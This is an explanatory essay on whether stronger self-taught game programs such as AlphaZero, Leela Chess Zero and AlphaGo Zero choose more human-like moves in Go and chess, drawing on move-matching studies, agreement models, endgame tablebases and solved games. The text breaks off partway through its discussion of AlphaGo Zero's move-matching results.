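# Do stronger AI systems play more like humans? Evidence from AlphaZero-style programs in Go and chess

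## The claim and how it can be measured

AlphaZero is a program that plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented it in December 2017, and it beat a champion program in each game. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games to learn from. It started with random moves and improved through self-play, which means learning from games against itself.

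AlphaZero learned to play in ways that differ from human play in some respects, but it also rediscovered much of what people play in the opening. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the program, reports that it found each of the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them frequently during training. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared the moves of eight versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, with those of ordinary online players. The strong versions chose the human move more often than the weak ones did, which is odd because nothing in the training rewards it. If a program plays more like a human as it improves, perhaps the moves that still look inhuman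 are the ones it has yet to get right.

### Two games and a scale of strength

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In chess, games between good players often end in draws. Early in a Go game a player has hundreds of legal moves, while a chess player typically has around thirty. So a program that picked moves at random would match the human move about once in thirty tries in chess, and far less often in Go.

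Players and programs in both games have an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 75%, counting a draw as half a win. In a 2017 match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about how close AlphaZero comes to perfect play, converts this 64% score to a lead of only about 100 Elo. Critics also thought Stockfish's settings had weakened it. By the post's estimate, AlphaZero was somewhat less than 700 points ahead of the best humans in chess, and AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in Go, was more than 1,500 ahead.

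Both programs are superhuman, which means only that they are stronger than the best human players. A perfect player would never make a move that worsens the result it could force against the best defence. *Truth From Zero?* puts perfect chess at a rating of 3,500 to 3,600, not far above AlphaZero, but acknowledges that many people find this too low. In Go, the 1,500 points already gained show that human professionals had at least that much left to learn, but not how much the program still has to learn.

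### How the program trains itself

An AlphaZero-style system combines a neural network with tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. The network takes a board position *s* and outputs **p**, a probability for each legal move, and *v*, an estimate of the result from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The probabilities **p** are a policy, meaning a rule for choosing a move in each position. A program that plays the most probable move in **p** without searching is playing as a raw network.

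The program normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero's is nearly the same. The search consists of many short simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training. Each simulation starts at the current position and at every step takes the move with the highest sum *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions found so far beneath that move, and *U* is a bonus proportional to the network's probability for the move divided by one plus the number of earlier visits. The bonus favours moves that the network rates as likely at first, but it shrinks as a move is visited more, so further visits depend increasingly on *Q*. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and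 the search uses that estimate to update the averages of all the moves that led there.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, **π**. Suppose a position has three plausible moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search finds that the first move leads to a bad position, so it runs only 160 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, with 1,280 on the second and 160 on the third. In the simplest setting, **π** is each move's share of the simulations, which here is 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The result, *z*, is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, from the point of view of the player to move.

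Every position from these games becomes a training example. The training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network's estimate *v* is close to the actual result. The middle term is small when **p** resembles **π**, so it trains the network to predict the search's move probabilities. In the example this term is 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network learned to give 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 without searching. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. The cycle then repeats, because a better **p** and *v* improve the search, which supplies better targets. AlphaGo Zero trained this way on 4.9 million games in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that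 had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The Go programs Leela Zero and KataGo also use this loop. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) estimated that KataGo reached the level of a strong professional, or perhaps just past the best humans, with about a fifth of the self-play computation that Leela Zero needed for the same level.

The loss uses no human data. Its targets are the move probabilities produced by the search and the result of the game. If the network learns to assign high probability to the moves that people favour, the cause must be the game itself or something that networks and people have in common as learners.

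### Why anyone would expect it

The general idea that better networks become more human-like comes from outside board games. Gwern Branwen described it in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in the months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters (175 billion). It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built into it. Gwern calls the wider pattern the "blessings of scale". He argues that small networks are brittle and unstable, and that many of their faults go away when the network, its data and the computation all grow together. He also writes that training on more and harder tasks leads to "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness".

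He also offers a mechanism, though he calls the theory heavily debated. On this theory, a big network contains a vast number of possible solutions to its task. Those that memorise examples or exploit superficial cues are the quickest to learn, so they dominate at first. Given enough varied data, they begin to fail, and solutions that capture the real structure of the problem take over. This would lead to human-likeness only if people have found the same structure, an assumption the essay mostly leaves implicit.

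AlphaZero is only a brief entry in Gwern's long list of successes. He credits it with superhuman Go "without 'delusions'", meaning gross misjudgements of a position, and attributes this to a bigger model and a richer training signal. He adds that it plays at professional level without any search, but he doesn't say that it plays like a human. His evidence for human-likeness is that image and language networks show closer matches to brain activity, more human linguistic biases and more human errors in classifying pictures. Those networks learned from text and photographs produced by people, so the resemblance may come from the data. AlphaZero had no such data, so it is a much cleaner test of the idea than GPT-3 could be.

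The models he wrote about in 2020 are small and old by today's standards. His later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, still calls neural networks the most human-like AI software yet made, but it also lists many ways they are unlike humans.

### Three claims

Applied to Go and chess, the idea comes apart into three claims, any of which could be true while another is false.

- **Claim A.** As a program climbs from random play towards the strength of human experts, it agrees with human moves more and more often.
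- **Claim B.** The agreement goes on rising after the program has passed the best humans.
- **Claim C.** When a superhuman program still makes inhuman moves, meaning moves that strong human players would almost never choose, this shows that it has room to improve.

Claim A is modest. A beginner program that leaves its queen to be captured plays differently from nearly everyone, so learning to protect its queen makes its play more like other players'. Claim A would fail only if self-play produced competent play that was unlike human play from the start.

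It is harder to predict what should happen above human strength. A superhuman program must sometimes choose different moves from the best humans, or it would play no better than they do. Claim B could still be true, because a weaker program may disagree with humans in many positions where it blunders, while a stronger one disagrees in fewer positions that matter more. Alternatively, agreement might peak near human level and then decline. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), written by Evan Hubinger, describes a pattern similar to this second one. Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, had noticed that more powerful image networks had clearer and more understandable concepts than weaker ones. He expected the trend to hold up to about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". His view was a conjecture at the time, and it was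 about concepts rather than moves. If the same pattern held for moves in Go and chess, claim A would be true and claim B false.

Claim C draws a conclusion about particular moves from an average. The argument is roughly that, in game after game, training has removed inhuman habits and left human ones in place, so a habit that strong humans would never share is probably one that training hasn't reached yet. If a superhuman program still has such habits, more training should remove them and make it stronger.

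In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, former world chess champion Garry Kasparov (2018) was pleased to find that AlphaZero had "a dynamic, open style like my own". He wrote that other programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, but AlphaZero programs itself, so its style "reflects the truth". If the truth resembles Kasparov's chess, then a move unlike any human's is suspect, though Kasparov did not draw that conclusion.

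The opposite argument is equally natural. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute during AlphaGo's 2016 match with Lee Sedol argued that professionals failed to see the program's strength because they didn't understand the meaning of its moves. AlphaGo was optimised only to win by at least half a point, and a larger margin had no extra value. On this reading, very thorough optimisation produces moves that look strange to a weaker player, and they should look stranger as the system gets stronger.

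One strange move can't show which of these is right, because a brilliant discovery and an uncorrected fault can look the same to a human. What happens to the move later is more informative. If stronger versions drop it, or if someone finds a way to punish it, that supports C. If stronger versions keep it and human professionals start to copy it, the move was never evidence of a weakness. Average agreement with human moves can't distinguish these cases.

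### What "human-like" can mean

People who knew AlphaZero well described its play in seemingly contradictory ways. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a strong chess player, told a conference in December 2017 that it played "in a third, almost alien, way", like neither a human nor a program, as MIT Technology Review reported. A year later, DeepMind (2018) called the style "unconventional" and, on the same page, quoted Kasparov's remark that it was much like his own. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention many commentators who found AlphaZero more human than earlier engines. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison, since AlphaZero may look human next to Stockfish but not next to a grandmaster. The word "human" also covers several different things.

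It can mean choosing the same moves. This is the easiest sense to count, and claims A and B are about it.

Playing like a human can mean making the same mistakes. Two equally strong players may go wrong in quite different positions, and a program could agree with humans on nearly all the good moves and still have faults that no human has. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore distinguish matching overall human performance from matching individual human decisions. Suppose two players each choose badly in 10 positions out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, they would both go wrong in about one position. If they both go wrong in six, they share some weakness. Error consistency measures how much two players fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

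Playing like a human can mean having the same concepts, such as the safety of the king or the value of a rook. Researchers look for these concepts in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. According to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com report on one such study, AlphaZero developed internal representations closely related to human concepts. Its treatment of material (which side has more pieces, and what they are worth) grew closer to Stockfish's evaluation for a time, then moved away from it. Players who share concepts can still choose different moves. For example, both may see that a king is exposed but disagree about whether to sacrifice a pawn to attack it.

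It can also mean a style that experts recognise as human, which is what Kasparov meant. Experts notice plans and risks that develop over many moves, which a count of single moves misses. But they also know who is playing, and the games they see have often been selected for them. Only ten of the hundred games AlphaZero played against Stockfish were public in December 2017, and AlphaZero won all ten.

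Silver, Hubert and colleagues use "human-like" in another sense, to describe how a program searches. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and they call this selective approach "arguably" more human-like. They may well be right, but a person looks at far fewer positions than either program, and a selective search can still lead to a move no person would make.

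### Move-matching accuracy

The standard measure for the first sense is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from games between humans in which the program's first choice is the move the human played. Here is an invented example with four chess positions.

| The human's move | Program's probability for it | Program's first choice | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptures a queen | 0.97 | The same move | Yes |
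| Castles | 0.55 | The same move | Yes |
| Develops a knight | 0.40 | A pawn advance, at 0.41 | No |
| Pushes an edge pawn | 0.01 | A rook move, at 0.60 | No |

The accuracy is two out of four, or 50%. This measure treats the two misses alike, although the program nearly chose the human's move in the third position and gave it almost no probability in the fourth. For that reason *Maia-2* (2024), a paper on a chess program built to imitate people, also reports perplexity, which is lower, and better, when the program assigns more probability to the moves humans made. In the example, perplexity is about 4.7, as if the program were guessing among four or five equally likely moves, mostly because of the edge pawn.

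No program can score 100%, because humans don't agree with each other. If 60% of players in some position castle, 30% move a knight and 10% do something else, the best single guess is right 60% of the time. Over a whole test, the ceiling is the average share of the most popular move in each position. Players of different strengths choose different moves, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out, so no one model can match all of them. *Maia-2* adds that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), accuracy was lowest at about 50 half-moves, in the middle game, where players probably have the widest range of sensible plans. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling lies, but in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) a program trained on human games to predict human moves got only about 56% right.

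Strong programs also often disagree with each other. In a comment under *Truth From Zero?*, its author checked ten of AlphaZero's games with Komodo, another top engine. Komodo's first choice was AlphaZero's move in 294 of 494 positions, or 59.5%. He noted that ten games is a small sample, but a program that matched human moves half the time would not be far below the rate at which these two engines agreed.

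One way to avoid the ceiling is to compare whole distributions of moves. Two players who each open with the king's pawn half the time and the queen's pawn the other half have identical habits, but they will make the same choice only half the time. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* (2006) compared the opening repertoires of people and machines this way and found a strong association between them. This method needs positions that many people have faced, so it rarely works outside the opening.

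Several design choices can change a test's result. Much of any accuracy figure comes from easy positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every model they examined did better as the gap between the best and second-best moves widened, often because the best move was obvious, such as taking back a piece. Part of the rise under claim A will therefore be trivial, because a program that learns to recapture will match human moves more often without becoming human-like in any interesting way. The study excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, to avoid memorised openings, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

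The result can also depend on which humans are in the sample. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mainly used amateurs rated between 1100 and 1900 on the website Lichess, where the average is 1525. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used professional Go games. A program could become more like professionals while becoming less like amateurs. The test positions also all come from human games, so they leave out positions that only a program's own inhuman moves would produce. If a program agrees with people in familiar positions but plays its own games into positions no person has reached, move-matching would overstate how humanlike it is.

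Finally, an AlphaZero-style system has two policies to test, one before the search and one after it, which differ greatly in strength. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. *Truth From Zero?* gives figures that place the best human players somewhere between the two. The accuracy that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked through training was the raw network's. It is evidence about claim A, but it can't test claim B, because even at the end of training the raw network was weaker than the best humans.

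## What theory and solved games predict

A strong program and a strong human will often choose the same move even if they think in completely different ways, because many positions have one best move and both players are good at finding it. Judging whether a program is human-like therefore requires knowing how much agreement skill alone would produce.

### A simple model of agreement

Take a set of positions in which one move is best and *k* other moves are plausible mistakes. A human finds the best move with probability *h*, and a program finds it with probability *e*. When either of them goes wrong, the mistake falls on one of the *k* other moves at random, and the program's mistakes have nothing to do with the human's. The two can then agree by both finding the best move, which has probability *eh*, or by happening to make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*)/*k*.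 Together:

agreement = *eh* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*)/*k*

Suppose the human is right half the time and there are four plausible mistakes, so *h* = 0.5 and *k* = 4.

| Program finds the best move | Both right | Same mistake | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Agreement rises by 15 percentage points, although the model assumes no resemblance between the program and the human. It rises with *e* whenever *h* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), that is, whenever the human does better than someone picking at random. Rising agreement is therefore the default, and on its own it is very weak evidence that a program resembles people. Agreement keeps rising in the same way when the program overtakes the human. The model predicts claim B as well as claim A.

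The model also sets a ceiling on agreement, because a perfect program agrees with the human only when the human is right, which here is half the time. With a human who is right 80% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 80% over the same range. If the model is roughly right, agreement should therefore rise faster with masters than with amateurs.

The model gives less support to claim C. When *e* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.5, the two players disagree in about 54% of positions, and in most of those only the human is wrong. The program has made a mistake in about 16% of the disagreements, compared with 10% of all positions, so a disagreement is only weak evidence that the program has erred. If the program is right 99% of the time, it has erred in fewer than 2% of disagreements. If the program and the human are both right 90% of the time, the program has erred in about half. A move that nearly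 all strong players reject is more suspicious than a disagreement with one amateur, but it too is weaker evidence of a mistake when the program is more accurate.

### Shared mistakes

The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is the most likely to fail. For example, a human might get 50 of 100 positions right. A weak program might get the same 50 right and 10 more, and make the same mistake as the human in 20 of the remaining 40. The two would then agree in 70 positions. If the program became perfect, agreement would drop to 50, because it would no longer share the human's mistakes. Programs trained on human games are the most likely to behave this way. A self-taught beginner might too, if it captured every piece it could, as many human beginners do.

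Counting matching moves can't separate shared skill from shared weakness, but error consistency can. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed this measure to compare image-recognition networks with people. It uses Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between two raters. If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in this share of cases:

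*c*(expected) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Kappa compares this with the share observed:

κ = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

κ is 0 if the two fail on the same cases only as often as expected by chance, 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones.

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. They will therefore agree 82% of the time by chance, so that level of agreement is no evidence of shared weakness. If they agree 86% of the time, κ is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22, which is a modest amount of shared weakness. Out of 100 positions, they would both be wrong in three. Unrelated errors would overlap this much about 6% of the time, so a serious test needs many more positions.

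Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two chess players who fail in the same position by choosing different bad moves count as consistent. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that making the same errors is necessary for having the same strategy but doesn't prove it, just as two different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. A more basic obstacle for board games is that someone has to know which moves are mistakes.

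### One value, many best moves

The model also assumed that each position has a single best move. Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players see the whole board. Every position in such a game has exactly one value, the result that each side can guarantee against the other's best play. This isn't guaranteed in games with partners or several players. The value can be found by working backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw.

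A position has only one value under perfect play, but several moves often preserve it. If 12 of the 30 legal moves in a position keep the draw, a perfect player can choose any of the 12. In a lost position every legal move is perfect in this sense, because none of them makes the result worse. The Dutch novelist and chess writer Tim Krabbé made fun of this by typing out an opening of only "perfect" moves without looking at a board, assuming, as most experts do, that the starting position is a draw. He said the result resembled a game between weak club players.

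People choosing between equally good moves tend to follow convention. Suppose two moves are equally good, and 90% of humans play the first because their books recommend it. A weaker program that wrongly rates the second move as bad will match the human move 90% of the time. A perfect program that chooses between the two at random will match it half the time, and one that always plays the second will match it 10% of the time. So agreement can fall a long way as a program gets stronger, even if its new moves are exactly as good as the human ones.

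When several moves are equally good in theory, a player who wants to win chooses among them by the opponent's weaknesses. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for a board game that ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that merely preserved the draw would miss many chances against fallible players, so this one sorts draws into classes and heads for those that opponents are likely to find hard to hold. In the standard game, its opponents nearly always made a mistake on the way to one such class of ending and lost. A commenter under *Truth From Zero?* argued similarly that the player with the highest possible Elo rating would be the one best at steering imperfect opponents into error, and that it would have more room to do this if perfect play allowed many options.

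AlphaZero's training gives it a preference of this kind, though nobody designed it to. Its estimate *v* is an average result of games against itself, including the mistakes made in them. Among moves that all lead to a draw, it should therefore favour those after which an opponent like itself errs most often. As it improves, those mistakes become rarer and there is less basis for the preference. A nearly perfect program might choose between drawing moves almost arbitrarily, and its agreement with people in those positions would then be an accident of training.

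### Does variety shrink near the top?

We would have more reason to expect convergence if there were only a few ways to play very well. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue for something close to this in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They define a strategy as a complete plan for playing a game and study how strategies fare against each other. Much of the difference between strategies is plain strength, where A beats B, B beats C, and A also beats C. But strategies can also form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

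A game's strategies can be arranged by strength, with the weakest at the bottom and the width at each height showing the amount of cycling. The paper's hypothesis is that for games people enjoy, the resulting figure is shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is a point because very few strategies are so bad that they lose to everything. The middle is wide because many styles there counter one another. The shape narrows again near the top because the strongest players have an answer to most styles and the result depends on skill.

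Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is very wide. Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. The cycle is possible because each player could use half the board to send the other a message of about 1,000 bits, coded in the placement of stones, and both could still win or lose afterwards. Strategies could use these messages to identify each other and then win or lose on purpose. The paper acknowledges that no human would play like that.

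The evidence for the narrowing at the top comes from experiments instead. For most of the games they studied, the researchers created about 1,000 players from two standard search methods. They varied the search depth and random seed, and included some players that tried to lose. They then worked out how each player did against the others. To measure the width, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of strategies that no other strategy beats on average. The strategies in this mixture formed the top cluster. The researchers removed these and repeated the procedure on the rest. A large cluster means many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

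In real games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller among weaker and stronger strategies. These games included Go on a 3 by 3 board, and even at that size the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy. The pattern failed in some games that theorists invented. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces between several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play improved. *JiangJun* (2023) tested for the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, and found that cycling was strongest among players with middling ratings.

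This gives some support for convergence, but less than the narrow tip suggests. The clusters are based on who beats whom, and two strategies could have identical results against every opponent yet play different moves on every turn, as two perfect players in a drawn position can. We also don't know how close the best humans are to the tip. If they are still in the wide part, a stronger program could settle on one of the few very strong styles and still play unlike any human.

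The result helps explain why AlphaZero could learn by playing only itself. In a game full of cycles, a new version can beat the old one without being stronger in general. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that tree search and a well-designed network start a program above the widest part of the spinning top, so beating the latest version usually means real progress.

### Common positions are learned first

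Another possible source of resemblance is the order in which a program learns. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up in the training games of AlphaZero-style systems. The counts followed Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies, with the *n*th most common position appearing in proportion to 1/*n*^α. In their games α was between about 0.8 and 1. At α = 1, the tenth most common position appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

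Earlier researchers had found the same law in human games of chess and Go. Neumann and Gros showed that it also appears, with a slightly different α, when the moves are random. So it comes from the way games branch, not from human taste. Every game passes through the starting position, a large share pass through the positions that follow popular first moves, and after 30 moves nearly every game has reached a position that no other game shares.

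In Connect Four, where a solver can compute the true result of any position, the networks' estimates were most accurate for common positions and got worse as positions became rarer. Larger networks were more accurate overall. Common positions come early in the game, when almost everything is still undecided, and a conventional solver takes far longer to solve them than late ones. The networks still did best on these harder positions, apparently because they had seen them most.

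Human players also see the opening position in every game and never see most other positions. If they also learn best what they see most, programs and people should be reliable in the same common positions, and a program's worst moves should come in rare ones. This is an inference, because Neumann and Gros did not test humans. After the first few moves, positions that are common in a program's games may also be rare in human games.

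In their study, playing strength in checkers and in Oware, a mancala game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other Oware networks trained with different settings got higher ratings, so these had not reached perfect play.

The proposed explanation is that Oware and checkers both remove pieces until one player has none, so many different games finish in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware networks judged these endings better than smaller networks did, but judged the openings worse. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions and later got worse at them again. The gain in endings is worth less than the loss in openings, because tree search can solve most simple endings unaided, while the opening requires judgement. Neumann and Gros suspect that the early positions suffer because their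 training targets keep shifting as the program improves, whereas the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. They found the effect harder to see in checkers than in Oware. Chess and Go don't end in a few common positions, so there is no particular reason to expect the same decline in them. Still, the agreement model gives no reason to expect a larger network to match people more closely unless it is also stronger.

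### Chess endings with known answers

Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like from the starting position, but tablebases record perfect play for positions with few pieces. To build one, a computer lists every checkmate possible with a given set of pieces, then every position from which a player can give checkmate at once, then every position in which the opponent can't avoid that, and so on until it finds no new positions. All the remaining positions are draws. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

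The first surprise was the length of some wins. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position in which a rook and knight need 243 moves to win a piece from two knights. Experts had believed that this ending was a draw, but about 95% of its positions are won. With seven pieces, some wins take more than 500 moves. In 2000 other researchers found a 262-move checkmate in the same rook-and-knight ending. Krabbé played through it and called the experience eerie. "They are not human", he wrote of the moves, adding that a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner would.

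Some of this strangeness comes from an extra rule that tablebase lines typically follow, in which the winner takes the quickest route and the loser the slowest. A human would happily take a slower win that was easier to follow, and a perfect player could too. But some positions leave no such choice. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022), an article about the first partial eight-piece tablebases, gives an example from a game in the 1998 world under-18 championship. Black could force checkmate in 370 moves, and only one move kept the win. A modern engine using six-piece tablebases picked that move within a minute but rated Black only slightly better. In another position, White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position. The white king takes 129 moves to cross from one side of the board to the other and down to the second row, and then goes all the way back.

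People can sometimes win long endings. The same article describes an eight-piece position from Kasparov's 1990 world championship match against Anatoly Karpov. The tablebase confirms that the position was winning for Kasparov, and he won it in under 40 moves.

Tablebases also make it possible to mark a program's moves right or wrong without asking a stronger program. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for Leela Chess Zero. They used two of its networks: a weak one from very early in training, with a self-play rating of 1717, and a strong one rated 3062. Each network chose a move in every position of nine endings with three or four pieces, first as a raw network and then with a search of 400 simulations. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into something less or a draw into a loss. Adding up the nine endings, about 20.7 million positions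 in all, gives these error rates:

| | Raw network | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or one in about 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. Training and search both push the program towards perfect play without any human examples. A player who is always right must match every human who is right, so some convergence with good human play follows.

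In the ending of queen against rook, the raw network still went wrong most often at distances from checkmate that few positions share. This fits the idea that networks learn rare cases last, although Haque and colleagues measured rarity in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. Search removed all the mistakes that a short calculation could expose, but in one winning position both the raw network and the search chose a king move that threw away the win. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to detect the mistake.

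*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) found some mistakes that a human clearly wouldn't make, in endings where one side has only a king and a pawn. If the stronger side is attacking the pawn, human players usually take it. With a queen and rook against the pawn, an overwhelming advantage, Stockfish's network playing without search gave up the win in 2,388 of 931,942 won positions. The pawn was under attack in 87% of those cases. Leela's network, also without search, failed in 1.1% of positions, more than four times as often, and the pawn was under attack in about half of them. In three endings with four pieces, both programs made far fewer mistakes when they searched 400 positions.

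More search doesn't always find the best move. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela failed to find after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a tempting capture and only 7.4% followed the check that begins the solution. The network had rated the capture about twice as likely to be best as the check. The winning line also includes a sacrifice by a side that is already behind in material, so it looks pointless until the search has found the whole checkmate.

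This evidence gives Claim C mixed support. Some of the programs' inhuman moves in these endings were mistakes, and better training or more search removed nearly all of them. But the tablebases also contain many correct moves that no human would find, and a perfect program would have to play some of them. A move's strangeness therefore doesn't show whether it is a mistake.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used the same kind of database, six-piece tablebases, to identify people's mistakes in a large collection of recorded games. Testing Leela on those positions and calculating the error consistency between it and the people who played them would show directly whether they share weaknesses, but neither of the two studies of Leela's endings did this.

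### Does the perfect player look human?

In checkers, expert play can be compared with perfect play over a whole game. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the computation ran on and off for 18 years. They solved the game only "weakly", meaning they found a strategy that never loses from the starting position, but not the right move for every possible position.

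The proof that checkers is a draw confirmed what grandmasters had believed for decades. The researchers started the proof with a single line of play that the human literature considered best, because it led the computer straight to relevant positions. When they later checked the proof's main lines against published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in that analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* reports that top players already drew so often that championship tournaments have picked the first three moves at random since 1934.

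ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* reports that Marion Tinsley, the greatest of those players, lost seven games in 45 years. Two of those losses were to Chinook, the program built by Schaeffer's group, in a 1992 match that Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws. Schaeffer called him "as close to perfect as is humanly possible". In the agreement model, Tinsley's *h* was close to 1. A program that approached perfection would almost have to choose the same moves as him, except where several moves were equally good.

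Still, experts were wrong about some checkers positions for decades. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows one that masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted them in less than a second. Schaeffer's slides, *One Jump Ahead*, present what is probably the same case as the "100-year position". Analysts had declared it a win after a century of study, but one lookup in the endgame database showed a draw. Experts would have thought that a perfect program was misplaying that position.

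Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs by trapping them in lines, is a much larger game, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, found that it too is a draw, again as experts had predicted. The paper prints a complete perfect game, but the moves are poor evidence that perfect play looks human, because human games influenced which positions Takizawa chose to solve. Many different sets of positions would have proved the draw, and where a program's estimates for two positions were equal, he gave priority to the one that appeared more often in a database of 61,549 human games. A different rule might have produced an equally perfect game that looked much less familiar.

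Some positions in Takizawa's computation that looked hopelessly one-sided took unexpectedly long to solve. He suspects that Edax, the Othello program he used, makes large, systematic errors when judging positions that are unlikely to occur in real games, which would fit the finding about common positions.

How closely a perfect player resembles a human seems to depend mainly on how far ahead the reason for its move lies. When a short calculation shows that only one move works, both experts and a perfect player find it. In a quiet, drawn position, many moves keep the draw, so the resemblance depends on whether the perfect player happens to share human conventions. Perfect play looks least human in wins that take hundreds of moves, where each move is correct for a reason no human can see. Such wins are probably rare in ordinary human games, so a program could learn to play them perfectly without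 noticeably changing how often its moves match those of humans.

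## How often stronger programs choose human moves

The AlphaGo Zero paper and the paper on Maia, a chess program that imitates people, both report how often self-taught programs choose the move a human played. In both Go and chess, the stronger self-taught networks matched human moves more often. These were side results, however, and they provide little evidence about programs much stronger than the best humans.

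### AlphaGo Zero and professional moves

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. The first run took three days and used a network with 20 blocks of layers. The second took about 40 days and used 40 blocks and 29 million self-play games. The researchers measured how often the networks chose the same moves as professional players in games from the GoKifu collection. For comparison, they trained a 20-block network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from the KGS Go server.

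| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |

A player choosing at random would match a professional's move less than 1% of the time, so self-play alone took the program from almost no agreement with professionals to about half. This strongly supports claim A. A good human player does about as well. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), one of the authors, a 6-dan player, guessed experts' moves in randomly chosen positions and got 52% right, give or take 5.8 points. He and AlphaGo Zero were tested on different positions, so the comparison is rough.

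In apparent contrast, Silver and colleagues wrote that the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". They drew this conclusion because a network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, yet after less than 24 hours of training AlphaGo Zero could beat a player built on that network.

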